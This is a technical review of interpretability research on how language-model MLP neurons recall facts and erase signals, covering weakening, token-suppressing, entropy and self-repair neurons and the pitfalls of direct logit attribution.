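Explanations of factual recall usually start from an account that Geva, Bastings and colleagues proposed in 2023, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. In this account, early MLP layers add attributes to the representation of the subject at the last token of its name. Information about the relation reaches the last position of the prompt. Attention heads then extract the attribute that fits the relation and carry it to that position, where the model makes its prediction.

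*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) illustrates these steps with the idealized prompt "Michael Jordan plays". Once attention has brought "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", an MLP layer can combine the two names into one direction that stands for the basketball player. It can also map that direction to an output vector with large components along several other directions, such as the one for basketball. Another attention head takes this information to "plays", and the model predicts "basketball". The relation is already at the last position in this prompt, but attention would have to bring it there in "The sport that Michael Jordan plays is".

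Each position receives information only from earlier text, so the model's computation at "Jordan" can't depend on the rest of the sentence. The model may therefore add his sport, city and birthplace, although the answer will need only one of them.

Later work qualifies this account. Balogh (2026) found in *Darkness Visible* that the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small mostly adjusts answers that attention has already brought to the last position. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* that treating MLP neurons as stores of facts oversimplifies how models express them. Neither paper rules out the sequence of steps, which remains a reasonable starting hypothesis.

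### The prediction about strengthening and weakening neurons

Gerstner and Schütze linked strengthening neurons to the step that adds attributes, which also happens in the early-middle layers and involves writing related concepts to the residual stream. The later removal by weakening neurons would correspond to "residual sharpening", a stage that Lad and colleagues had proposed.

If the prediction is right, ablating strengthening neurons at "Jordan" should make "basketball" harder to recover from that position, while ablating them at an unrelated word should have little effect. Ablating weakening neurons in the late layers should leave attributes such as "Chicago" stronger than usual. This might also make the correct answer less likely, but only if those attributes compete closely with it, so measuring accuracy alone could miss the effect.

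The choice of position also matters. What the MLP layers add at "Jordan" stays in that position's stream unless attention copies it elsewhere. A weakening neuron acting at "plays" can shrink only what has arrived there, so if attention copies only the basketball attribute, there is no "Chicago" to remove. Clearing old attributes in the late layers at "Jordan" would serve a different purpose, because the model uses that position to predict the word after the name.

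The preprint leaves these experiments to future work, and Oh and colleagues do not mention any in their summary of the 2026 paper on weakening neurons. The prediction is therefore best treated as untested.

Even a well-designed test could give a confusing result, because strengthening neurons also do much of the shrinking in gated models. Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured how much each MLP layer shrinks an average direction in the stream, in layers between one eighth and five eighths of the way through ten gated models. Strengthening neurons with negative gate values did at least 59% of the shrinking in every model. In Gemma-2B, Phi-3-mini and OLMo-1B, weakening neurons with positive gate values did most of the rest. In the other seven models, weakening neurons with positive gate values removed about as much as strengthening neurons with positive gate values added.

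Ablating all the strengthening neurons in a layer would therefore stop them from adding attributes and also stop most of the shrinking. An attribute that an earlier layer had written could end up stronger, so the experiment might seem to refute the prediction even if the prediction were true. Ablating the neurons only when their gate values are positive would avoid this problem.

The shrinking wasn't selective either. The next MLP layer shrank the previous layer's output less than it shrank that layer's output from a different token. So if "Chicago" fades from the stream in later layers, it wasn't necessarily removed for being irrelevant. Better evidence of that would be "Chicago" fading faster than "basketball" when the question is about sport, and more slowly when it is about cities. Dam and Gopalakrishnan's measurements also stop well before the last few layers, where unconditional weakening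 neurons are most common, so shrinking there may be more selective.

### Knocking out neurons in the last layer of GPT-2

Balogh's experiments are the clearest example of neurons that seem to hinder factual recall. Balogh studied the last of the 12 MLP layers in GPT-2 small, an ungated model with 124 million parameters, and used 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text to see when each neuron is active.

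Balogh identified 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons as "routing" neurons. Seven of them, the consensus neurons, are active on 79% to 91% of tokens and tend to be inactive on particular kinds of text, such as clause boundaries. The other 20 include neuron 2123, which has an activation above 1 on 11.3% of tokens, typically word fragments after which the model's next-token prediction is very uncertain. Balogh sorted these 20 into three groups by how often they are active on those tokens, then set each group's activations to zero.

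| Neurons set to zero | Number | Perplexity | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31.79 | |
| Neurons that promote words such as "the" and "in" | 5 | 31.86 | +0.2% |
| Neurons that lower the scores of wrong candidates | 10 | 32.20 | +1.3% |
| Neurons that detect paragraph and clause boundaries | 5 | 31.69 | −0.3% |
| All three groups | 20 | 32.44 | +2.1% |

Removing all 20 neurons does more damage (2.1%) than the three separate changes combined (1.2%), so the groups probably compensate partly for one another. The 2.1% doesn't include the effect of removing the seven consensus neurons, and Balogh doesn't compare it with the effect of removing 20 other neurons from the layer.

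"Routing" is also a loose description, because every token passes through the whole layer and zeroing only neuron 2123 changes perplexity by less than 0.1%. Balogh compares this neuron to a vote counter, whose removal doesn't change the election result.

To test whether the layer stores facts, Balogh used 160 prompts in 15 categories, including capitals, physics and music. He added up the contributions of the roughly 3,040 remaining neurons, starting with the largest, and checked where the correct answer ranked among all possible next tokens. The answer reached the top ten for only 18 prompts (11%). Most of these were in categories such as physics and historical events, and they included phrases with few plausible endings, such as "300,000 km per" followed by "second". None of the 15 capitals reached the top ten. For France, "Paris" ranked fifth in the full GPT-2 model but 6,092nd when only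 the neurons were used.

The median rank over all prompts was about 1,900. A random ordering of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a median of about 25,000, so the neurons evidently favour correct answers to some extent. For the languages of countries, though, the median was 26,530, no better than chance.

Balogh concludes that the last layer amplifies or suppresses information that attention has supplied and retrieves little itself. That seems right for this layer, and it is compatible with Geva and colleagues' account, which places retrieval in earlier MLP layers and at the subject's position. If an early layer writes "Paris" at the position of "France" and attention carries it to the end of the prompt, the last layer receives the answer through attention even though an MLP retrieved it. Balogh accepts that middle layers promote correct attributes.

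In a separate experiment with 20 prompts, Balogh used integrated gradients to find the 20 neurons in the last layer with the most influence on the answer to each prompt. Dai and colleagues had used this method in 2022 to find "knowledge neurons" in BERT, an earlier language model. Zeroing the neurons Balogh found in GPT-2 raised the correct answer's probability by 8.0 percentage points on average. The probability rose for 17 prompts, by up to 24.3 points, barely changed for two and fell by 2.1 points for one.

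Of the 20 neurons zeroed for each prompt, an average of 7.3 belonged to the routing group, compared with about 0.18 expected by chance. Balogh acknowledges that chance is too weak a baseline, because both selection methods favour influential neurons. It is more telling that eight of the routing neurons were each zeroed for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, because a neuron that stored the capital of France should not also be among the most influential for a question about Jupiter. But about 13 of the neurons zeroed for each prompt were outside the routing group, so we can't attribute the whole 8.0 points to that group.

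### Why suppression can help ordinary text and hurt facts

Balogh's explanation is that the last layer is tuned for common cases, which makes it worse on rare ones. For the prompt "In 1969, astronauts landed on the", the stream already favours "moon" before the last layer. The five neurons that promote function words push the prediction towards "the", the next group lowers the scores of wrong candidates, and the rest of the layer brings the prediction back to "moon". Ten of 12 prompts followed this pattern.

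A push like this can be useful even though it is wrong here. Suppose a model gives a function word a probability of 70% and a particular name 20%, and the last layer changes these to 80% and 10%. The loss falls by 0.13 nats if the function word comes next and rises by 0.69 nats if the name does. Across the cases where one of the two comes next, the change lowers the average loss if the name is correct less than about 16% of the time. The model's original probabilities implied about 22%. The change therefore helps if the model tends to overrate names enough, but it halves the name's probability even when the name is correct.

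This would explain why removing suppression can both improve factual recall and raise perplexity on Wikipedia text. However, the two results come from different sets of neurons. The perplexity figure is for the 20 neurons in the table, while the 8.0 points are for neurons chosen separately for each prompt. Balogh doesn't report results on the 20 factual prompts when the neurons in the table are zeroed.

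The two results also use different measures, and one can improve while the other worsens. If one correct token's probability falls from 90% to 80% and another's rises from 1% to 5%, the average probability falls by three points, but the average loss also falls, by 0.75 nats. Something similar seems to happen in this layer. In Balogh's figures for 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text, the complete last MLP layer lowers the probability of the actual next token by about one percentage point on average. Yet when all seven consensus neurons are active, the layer moves 7,674 correct tokens into first place and only 3,530 out of it. Removing influential neurons from this layer might therefore raise average probabilities on ordinary text as well as on facts. Zeroing the same neurons on both kinds of text and reporting the loss for each would show whether the effect depends on the kind of text.

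It isn't clear how much of this applies to weakening neurons, because Balogh gives no input-output cosines. From their description, the ten neurons that lower wrong candidates are token-suppressing neurons. They would also be weakening neurons if they read the directions of the tokens they lower. Their frequent activity is weak evidence of this, because GPT-2's constantly active neurons with opposed weights are mostly in its early layers. The model's weights are public, so anyone could check by computing only 27 cosines.

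### The dispute over knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues argued that two to five MLP neurons could account for a given fact. This claim, together with work on editing facts by changing MLP weights, led to what Niu and colleagues call the knowledge neuron thesis. In this view, MLP neurons work like dictionary entries, with patterns in the prompt as the keys and pieces of knowledge as the values.

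Niu and colleagues object that the same method for finding neurons works equally well for grammar. They traced the choice between singular and plural determiners, such as "this" and "these", to two neurons. That choice isn't a fact about the world, so a small set of influential neurons isn't evidence of stored facts in particular. They also argue that a real change of knowledge should carry over to synonyms and reversed statements. If we edit a model to say that the capital of France is Lyon, it should also say that Lyon is the capital of France. Edits made with the methods they tested did not reliably carry over in these ways.

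The objection shows that a model may need a neuron to answer a question even though the neuron doesn't store the answer. MLP weights may still store facts. A fact could be spread over hundreds of neurons, each contributing a little to many other facts.

An experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* separates these two possibilities unusually well. It gave Qwen3-0.6B questions about capitals with two options, such as Paris and Stockholm, and selected the 12 neurons in layers 14 and 21 whose removal did the most damage. It then changed their activations on ten questions not used to select them, and measured how much of the model's margin for the correct option was lost.

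| Activations given to the 12 neurons | Share of the margin lost |
|---|---|
| Zero | 27% |
| Average over other capital questions | 0% |
| Values from another question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Values from another question with the other correct letter | −1% |

Zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect, so the selected group meets the usual standard for being important to recalling capitals. But the model answers just as well when the selected neurons take the values they had for a different country, so they can't be supplying the information that distinguishes France from Sweden. They might instead respond to something all the questions share, such as the two-option format or the topic of capitals.

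The same paper also found neurons in Qwen3-1.7B for which using values from another question did as much damage as using zeros. An ordinary ablation test would identify both kinds of neuron as important, but only these show signs of carrying information about the particular question. Even these neurons might be passing on a fact that earlier layers retrieved.

Balogh tried a stricter version of the test by copying the activations of the 20 selected neurons from a question about one country to a question about another. If the neurons stored capitals, this should have made the model more likely to answer the second question with the first country's capital. In five pairs of countries, the probability of that answer changed by less than 0.02 percentage points. Balogh says that five pairs are very few. All the neurons were also in the last layer, where even Geva and colleagues' account gives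 little reason to expect stored facts.

A weakening neuron that reads the direction for "Chicago" and writes the exact opposite can influence which fact the model outputs, but it adds no new fact. But most weakening neurons also write partly in other directions, and that part of the output could carry a new attribute. If ablating such a neuron damaged recall, we would need to remove the opposing part and the rest separately to learn which part recall depended on.

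### Neurons for relations

Some neurons may help with one kind of relation, such as which company makes a product, rather than with a single fact or with prediction in general. Researchers have looked for these neurons by deactivating candidates for one relation and testing the model on facts that involve it and facts that don't. They found that many neurons contribute jointly and that no single neuron fully encodes a fact. Related relations often share neurons, and some of the neurons work across languages.

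Deactivating the neurons for one relation sometimes improved recall for other relations. This resembles Balogh's result, although the neurons are different. It suggests that facts can compete inside a model. Removing a neuron that promotes birthplaces might help a model name someone's employer, even if the neuron doesn't suppress anything. An improvement after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a neuron's weights oppose the signal it reads.

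The choice of categories can also determine what an experiment finds. Hirlimann, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) found no strong set of neurons for a benchmark category that links products to companies. When they narrowed it to cars and their makers, ablation had a much stronger effect. They concluded that the first result was weak because the broad category mixes several concepts which the model handles differently, not because their method had failed to find the neurons. They call this part of the work preliminary, and it needs some care because anyone who tries enough narrower categories will find one that gives a strong result. Tests of weakening neurons could have the same problem, since an average over a broad mixture of facts could show no effect even if particular neurons mattered a great deal for some of them.

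A neuron that helps a model answer questions about cars and their makers could also affect every question in that category without distinguishing Toyota from Ford. Swapping the neuron's activations between two car questions would test this, as a similar swap between capital questions did for Qwen3-0.6B.

The closest link between weakening neurons and recall comes from work on entropy neurons. Researchers ablated these neurons in models given prompts that contradicted what the models had learned in training. They concluded that entropy neurons normally suppress the prompt's answer in favour of the learned one. Both of the entropy neurons that Gerstner and Schütze identified in OLMo-7B are conditional weakening neurons. If those two have the same effect, some weakening neurons help a model rely on learned facts, which is a different role from removing unneeded attributes.

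## Other neurons that erase signals, lower token scores or reduce confidence

In 2023 and 2024, researchers found neurons that remove information from the residual stream, lower the scores of certain tokens or make a model less confident. They chose these neurons by the text that activates them, the tokens they affect, or how they respond when another part of the model is ablated, not by whether their input and output weights are opposed. Some may also be weakening neurons, but their effects alone don't show that, because a weakening neuron has to write against the direction it reads.

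### Erasing the current token

The first of these findings came from OPT, the family of ungated ReLU models. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita and colleagues looked in the first half of each model for neurons that respond to particular tokens whatever the context. They used more than five million tokens of text from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and computer code. They counted a neuron as a token detector if one to five tokens together accounted for at least 95% of its activations, and if each of those tokens activated the neuron at least 95% of the times the token appeared.

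The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 token detectors. Most respond to several forms of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". The researchers multiplied these neurons' output weights by the unembedding matrix to get their direct effect on each token's score. For example, a neuron in layer 10 responds to "school" and its variants. Its output raises the scores of "girl", "boy" and "district", which can all follow "school". It also lowers the scores of "school", "School" and "schools", and so removes evidence of the current token.

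In OPT models, more than 80% of token detectors have output vectors that point away from the tokens that activate them. If the directions were random, we would expect about half to do so. This suggests that the models actively remove information about the current token, in addition to obscuring it with later updates. Previously, the usual assumption was that only the later updates caused the loss.

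This evidence comes from the output weights, not from an intervention. It depends on the assumption that an early layer stores the current token along the same direction the unembedding matrix uses to score it. A stronger test would be to ablate the detectors and check whether the current token becomes easier to recover from later layers.

The detectors also can't be the only way OPT removes information about the current token. In the 66-billion-parameter model, they cover at most about 1,500 tokens in any one layer and somewhat over 10,000 across all layers, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000.

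Nobody seems to have measured how many token detectors are weakening neurons. A neuron that detects "school" would be one if it detected the word by the same direction it writes against, but it could instead use other directions. In the ungated 405-million-parameter models that Oh and colleagues trained, about seven in ten neurons write against the direction that activated them while barely changing the logits. The OPT detectors could therefore be part of a much more general pattern in ungated models.

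Repeating the OPT study on a gated model would require a different selection rule, because a ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero when inactive, while a gated neuron almost always adds something to the residual stream. Researchers could use the sign of the gate value instead, but they would miss anything the neuron writes when that value is negative.

### Lowering a particular set of tokens

Gurnee and colleagues identified token-suppressing neurons from their output weights alone. For each neuron in GPT-2 medium, they computed the cosine similarity between its output weights and the unembedding vector of every token. If a neuron affects one small set of tokens much more than the rest, a few of these cosines lie far from the others, which gives the distribution a high kurtosis. A positive skew then indicates a prediction neuron, which raises the scores of those tokens, and a negative skew indicates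 a token-suppressing neuron, which lowers them.

One token-suppressing neuron lowers the scores of whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are usually years. Another lowers the scores of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. In five GPT-2 medium models with different random starting weights, prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network onwards, with a sudden shift towards token-suppressing neurons at the very end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters show largely the same pattern.

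Gurnee and colleagues observed that token-suppressing neurons activate far more often when the next token belongs to the set whose scores they lower than when it doesn't. They suggested that these neurons act when the set is plausible but not certain. For example, either a year or a place could follow the words "She was born in". A neuron that lowers the scores of years in such contexts would often be active just before a year, but it could still improve the predictions if the model tends to overrate years there.

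Many prediction and token-suppressing neurons affect the same set of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues took this as evidence that the model combines several imperfect estimates of features such as whether the next token is a year. If four neurons' estimates have independent errors of the same size, averaging them halves the error. This explanation is plausible but depends on when the neurons are active. To test it, researchers could ablate the neurons that lower the scores of year tokens and check whether the model's probability for a year still matches how often years occur.

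Gerstner and Schütze classified neurons in OLMo-7B, a gated model, by the roles that Gurnee and colleagues defined. They also found prediction and token-suppressing neurons mostly in the final layers. Only 2,735 of the model's 352,256 neurons had any of these roles, and most of those neither clearly weaken nor strengthen what they read. In the largest models that Oh and colleagues trained, only about one neuron in twelve clearly changes the logits, so a method that looks for effects on particular tokens will miss most neurons.

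The only measurement of overlap with weakening neurons is the count in OLMo-7B. It was close to zero, but it relied on guessing the sign of each neuron's activation. If the count is right, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that token-suppressing neurons act when their tokens are plausible, because the easiest way to do that would be to read the direction for those tokens. They may instead read other cues in the context, such as the word "born".

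### Making every logit smaller

Entropy neurons lower a model's confidence while leaving the ranking of the tokens mostly unchanged. Katz and Belinkov noticed such neurons in GPT-2, and Gurnee and colleagues later rediscovered them independently and named them. Neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT-2 medium stood out because it had some of the largest weights in the model, but its output affected the differences between logits less than any other neuron's did. Training penalises large weights, so this neuron probably does something useful.

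When Gurnee and colleagues forced its activation to higher values, the model spread its probability over more tokens. This experiment didn't show what the neuron does on ordinary text. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out the mechanism and studied the neurons' natural activations. They searched the last layer for neurons that had large weights and whose effect varied little across tokens, and chose six in GPT-2 Small for closer study.

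The mechanism depends on directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. In GPT-2 Small, this matrix turns the 768-dimensional residual stream into 50,257 logits. A singular value decomposition of the matrix splits the stream into 768 perpendicular directions, ranked by how strongly they affect the logits, and about the last dozen have almost no effect. Entropy neurons write almost entirely to these last directions, so before normalisation their output barely changes any logit.

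An entropy neuron makes the residual stream longer. The final normalisation divides the whole stream by a number proportional to its length, so everything else in the stream shrinks, including the parts that determine the logits. Suppose the final stream has a length of 10 and gives two tokens logits that differ by 2. If an entropy neuron adds a vector that is perpendicular to the stream and affects neither logit directly, the stream gets longer and normalisation reduces the difference to less than 2.

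| Length of the added vector | New length of the stream | Logit gap after normalisation | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 88% and 12% |
| 10 | 14.1 | 1.41 | 80% and 20% |
| 17.3 | 20 | 1 | 73% and 27% |

By Pythagoras's theorem, a vector of length 17.3 doubles the length of the stream and so halves the logit gap. The neuron has to add a vector longer than the stream to halve the gap, which would explain the large weights.

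Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by mean-ablating neurons, first letting the final normalisation respond to the change in the stream, then holding the number it divides by at its original value. Over 25,600 tokens, fixing this number made the ablation's effect on the loss much smaller for the six entropy neurons, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. Most of the entropy neurons' influence therefore came from normalisation.

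The lower confidence acts as a hedge. In the two-token example, halving the gap raises the loss by 0.19 nats if the favoured token comes next and lowers it by 0.81 nats if the other one does. This reduces the average loss if the favoured token is wrong more than about 19% of the time, whereas the model's original probabilities put that chance at 12%. Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small hedges in this way. It slightly raises the loss on correct predictions but prevents very large losses on confident mistakes, such as when the model wrongly gives "otherapy" a high probability after "Mes".

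This neuron is especially active on repeated text, where models become very confident. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 sequences of 100 tokens, each followed by a copy of itself. During the copy, they capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first pass, and the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. Capping two of the other entropy neurons in the same way slightly raised the entropy, so not all six reduce confidence in this setting.

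Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in the gated models LLaMA2 7B and Gemma 2B, as well as in the ungated Pythia and Phi-2. In LLaMA2 7B, they again found last-layer neurons that change the entropy through normalisation and seldom change which token ranks first.

The only direct comparison with weakening neurons is again in OLMo-7B, where both entropy neurons are conditional weakening neurons. About 3.5% of the model's neurons belong to this class. If the last layer had the same share, two randomly chosen neurons would both be conditional weakening neurons about once in 800 tries. Still, two neurons from one model can't establish a general link.

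It also isn't obvious that these two neurons lower confidence. A weakening neuron shrinks a component of the stream. If the unembedding matrix maps that component to roughly zero, shrinking it makes the stream shorter, so normalisation enlarges the logits and the model becomes more confident. The neuron would lower confidence only if it pushed the component far enough past zero to make the stream longer, if the rest of its output lengthened the stream, or if its gate value were negative.

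A neuron in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 medium increases confidence in roughly this way. Its output weights have a cosine similarity of −0.886 with those of neuron 945, so it writes almost the opposite vector. Raising its activation shortens the stream and lowers the entropy. Comparing the length of the final stream with and without the two OLMo-7B neurons on ordinary text would show which effect they have.

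### Moving predictions towards common tokens

A model can also become less confident by giving each token a probability close to its overall frequency in text. Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons with this effect in Pythia 410M because its training data is public, so they could count how often each token appears. They took the logarithm of each token's frequency and subtracted the average of these logarithms. The result is a direction in the space of logits, with positive values for common tokens and negative values for rare ones.

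They then mean-ablated neurons in the last layer and measured the effect on the loss. They repeated the test but restored the logits to their original position along the frequency direction. If this removed much of the effect, the neuron acted mainly by making common tokens more or less likely relative to rare ones. They call such neurons token-frequency neurons and also found some in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B.

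Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M moves predictions towards the overall token frequencies by lowering the probability of common tokens and raising that of rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the model, which on average gives common tokens a higher probability than their frequency justifies. For example, if "the" makes up 5% of all tokens and the model gives it a probability of 8%, moving towards the overall frequency means lowering the probability of "the".

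Oh and colleagues saw a shift towards common tokens when they reversed the output weights of opposed neurons. One explanation is that such neurons normally suppress common tokens, and neuron 417 fits this explanation. However, Oh and colleagues' experiment used different models, and Stolfo and colleagues, whose examples all come from ungated models, didn't compare the input and output weights of their token-frequency neurons.

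### Neurons that stop erasing when a signal disappears

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied how later parts of a model compensate when one attention head is ablated on ordinary text. They ablated each head by replacing its output with the same head's output on unrelated text, and tested models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. Earlier studies had found this compensation on narrow tasks or by removing whole layers.

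When a head is removed, some of the compensation comes from neurons that stop erasing its output, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit of the correct token and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, leaving a net contribution of 0.3. Without the head, the neuron subtracts nothing, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, and the 0.7 difference is self-repair.

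Normalisation also offsets part of the effect of removing a head, by the reverse of the mechanism that entropy neurons use. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream shorter, so the final normalisation enlarges what remains. If the correct token has a logit of 10 and the head contributed 0.5 of it, 9.5 remains. Enlarging this by 2% gives 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that, on the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most, normalisation made up for about 30% of the head's direct effect, on average across many layers. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the figure as up to about 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. They warn that the 30% figure is only a rough indication, since the amount of self-repair varies enormously from token to token and sometimes exceeds the head's own effect.

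They give no overall share for anti-erasure because small changes to the experiment could change the result greatly. But a few neurons can be responsible for much of it. In Llama-7B, a gated model, they ablated head 8 in layer 30. In more than 40% of the cases they examined, a single one of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect.

Different neurons compensate on different text. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that compensated most on each token. No neuron was on the list for more than 16% of tokens. They suggested that these may be token-suppressing neurons, each of which erases a different set of tokens. They didn't compare the neurons' input and output weights, so it is unknown how many are weakening neurons.

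### Self-repair in newer gated models

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue for one in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They claim that the compensating parts already oppose the signal in the intact model, and that this opposition weakens in proportion to the signal. They tested this on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, all gated models tuned to follow instructions.

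Each model had to judge whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in their claim. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the difference between the "true" and "false" logits. The researchers changed these neurons' activations in steps, from their usual value to their value on the opposite statement. At each step, they measured how much later neurons and other directions in the weights supported or opposed the correct answer.

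If a later neuron starts compensating only after the model loses the signal, its contribution should stay flat at first and then rise. If it has been opposing the signal all along, its contribution should change in a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to three of the steps and used them to predict two others in between. The typical error was about 9% of the contribution's range.

Of the 81 later directions the researchers tested, 68 clearly responded to the change. They call 52 of them counterweights because these directions oppose the signal, while the other 16 reinforce it. One counterweight, neuron 7088 in layer 38 of Gemma, lowered the correct answer's score by 2.1 in the intact model. As the researchers removed the signal and then reversed it, the neuron's contribution to that score rose to +3.9.

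The straight lines are good evidence that these neurons don't switch on in response to damage, at least on this task. But the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about models in general, because Ahmad and colleagues tested only directions that strongly promote or suppress words for truth or falsity. They also acknowledge that their intermediate steps can't rule out other smooth curves.

In these models, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation checked. The difference from the earlier 30% may come from the size of the intervention. Giving one neuron its value from an almost identical statement probably changes the length of the residual stream vector much less than replacing a whole head's output with one from unrelated text.

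Counterweights resemble weakening neurons, since both oppose a signal more when it is stronger. Counterweights also tend to respond more when their reading weights align with the output of the neurons that carry the answer, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 across all the directions tested in each model. But this measure of alignment ignores sign, and it compares one neuron's output with another's input. A counterweight could read the signal along one direction and lower the answer along a different one, in which case it wouldn't be a weakening neuron. The cosine between each counterweight's own input and output weights would show whether this is the case.

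Gated models may also compensate for ablations without neurons specialised for erasing signals. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that in ten gated models, the next MLP layer cancels 15% to 46% of an average direction in the stream. Removing a component's output would also remove this cancellation, which would look like self-repair.

Most of this opposition comes from strengthening neurons with negative gate values. Weakening neurons with positive gate values contribute less, opposing the previous layer's output by 1.5% to 11.5% of its size. These measurements come from the early and middle layers, whereas Rushing and Nanda examined neurons in the last layer, where the balance could differ.

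Two models trained by Dam and Gopalakrishnan could be used to test how much this general opposition contributes. For one, they continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of Swish. The average cosine similarity between the outputs of neighbouring layers rose from −0.184, which means they partly cancelled, to +0.021. In the other, trained with Swish unchanged, it was −0.170. Ablating the same attention heads in both models would show how much self-repair depends on negative gate values. The comparison would have to allow for the modified model being slightly worse at prediction, with a loss 0.165 nats higher.

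### The types side by side

The definitions rest on different properties, so the same neuron can belong to several of these types.

| Type | What it reads | What it writes | What changes in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakening neuron | Any direction in the stream | Roughly the opposite direction, when its gate value is positive | Depends on how later layers and the unembedding matrix use that direction |
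| Token detector in OPT | The current token | Usually a vector that promotes possible next tokens and opposes the current one | Possible next tokens become more likely; the effect of the erasure itself is untested |
| Token-suppressing neuron | Probably cues that a set of tokens is plausible | A direction that lowers the scores of that set | Those tokens become less likely |
| Entropy neuron | Varies; one in GPT-2 Small responds to repeated text | A large vector in directions that barely affect the logits | All logits shrink, usually without changing which token ranks first |
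| Token-frequency neuron | Not established | A vector that raises or lowers common tokens relative to rare ones | The prediction moves towards or away from overall token frequencies |
| Anti-erasure neuron | A signal that depends on an earlier component | A vector that opposes the token the component promotes | That token becomes less likely, but less so after ablation of the component |
| Counterweight | A signal from the neurons that carry the answer | A vector that opposes the answer, directly or through later layers | The answer's lead shrinks in proportion to the signal |

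## What the findings mean for interpretability methods

Some common interpretability methods assume that whatever a component adds to the residual stream stays there. Others assume that one short description covers everything a neuron does. Neurons that weaken signals can make both assumptions wrong, and so can other components that erase signals.

### Crediting components for their effect on the logits

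Direct logit attribution multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix to find how much that output adds to each token's logit. The contributions of all components sum to the correct logit, but the individual contributions can be misleading because the method ignores how later components respond to each output.

Suppose an early attention head adds 3 to the logit of "Paris", a neuron in a later layer subtracts 2.5, and an attention head after that adds 1. Whether 3 is the right measure of the early head's contribution depends on why the neuron subtracted 2.5.

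| | Neuron removes five sixths of what it reads | Neuron always subtracts 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for the early head | 3 | 3 |
| Credit for the late head | 1 | 1 |
| Fall in the logit without the early head | 0.5 | 3 |
| Fall in the logit without the late head | 1 | 1 |

If the neuron always subtracts 2.5, the early head's credit is accurate. If the neuron instead removes a fixed share of what it reads, ablating the early head also eliminates the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.5. The early head then has three times the late head's credit but half its effect. A weakening neuron removes a fixed share as long as its gate value stays the same, because what it writes is proportional to its input value.

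*An adversarial example for direct logit attribution*, by Jett Janiak and three colleagues, reports an error of this kind in a real model. GELU-4L is a small, ungated research model with four layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. The researchers measured how much of each component's output remained in the stream at later points by taking the dot product of the stream with the output and dividing it by the output's squared length. A value of 1 means the output is fully present, and 0 means it is gone.

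On 300 random samples of training text, the measure of one first-layer attention head's output stayed close to 1 until the end of the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the attention part of the third. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction to this output, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of it. When the researchers subtracted the output from the information that these six heads copy, most of the erasure disappeared and the measure stayed at 0.91. The six heads were therefore responding to that output, as in the left-hand column of the table.

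Janiak and colleagues tested how this affects attribution, using the model's top two predictions at every position in 30 texts. They compared how much of the difference between the two logits was attributed to the first-layer head and how much to the erasure of its output. The correlation was −0.70, and the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first-layer head's apparent contribution on average.

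They also wrote four prompts to mislead direct logit attribution. One describes something in a cupboard, "either on the top or on the", and the model correctly predicts "bottom". The method credits the first-layer head with favouring "bottom" over "top". When the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its credit stayed the same. The head writes in favour of "bottom" whatever the text is about, so its credit can't come from using the description of the cupboard. For comparison, they ran the same test on the head with the highest credit for each prompt, and those credits changed a great deal.

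The researchers chose "bottom" and the other three answers because the head's output happened to point towards them. The prompts show that large errors are possible, but not how common they are. The erasing components were attention heads, so the study supports a general warning about erasure but isn't evidence about neurons that weaken signals.

In gated models, searching only for neurons with opposed weights would miss most of the erasure, because most of the shrinking that Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured came from strengthening neurons with negative gate values.

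Janiak and colleagues recommend testing attributions on prompts with different correct answers. If "top" is correct in half the prompts and "bottom" in the other half, a constant push towards "bottom" averages out. This works for their head because its contribution hardly depends on the text, but it would not help with a signal that always favours the correct answer and then loses five sixths of its strength. For such a signal, researchers have to change the component's activation and rerun the rest of the model.

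### Describing a neuron by its texts or its tokens

Many tools describe a neuron by the texts that activate it most strongly. For the "again" neuron in OLMo-7B, this method leaves out the "once again" texts, where the neuron's role is clearest, because its activations there are weaker.

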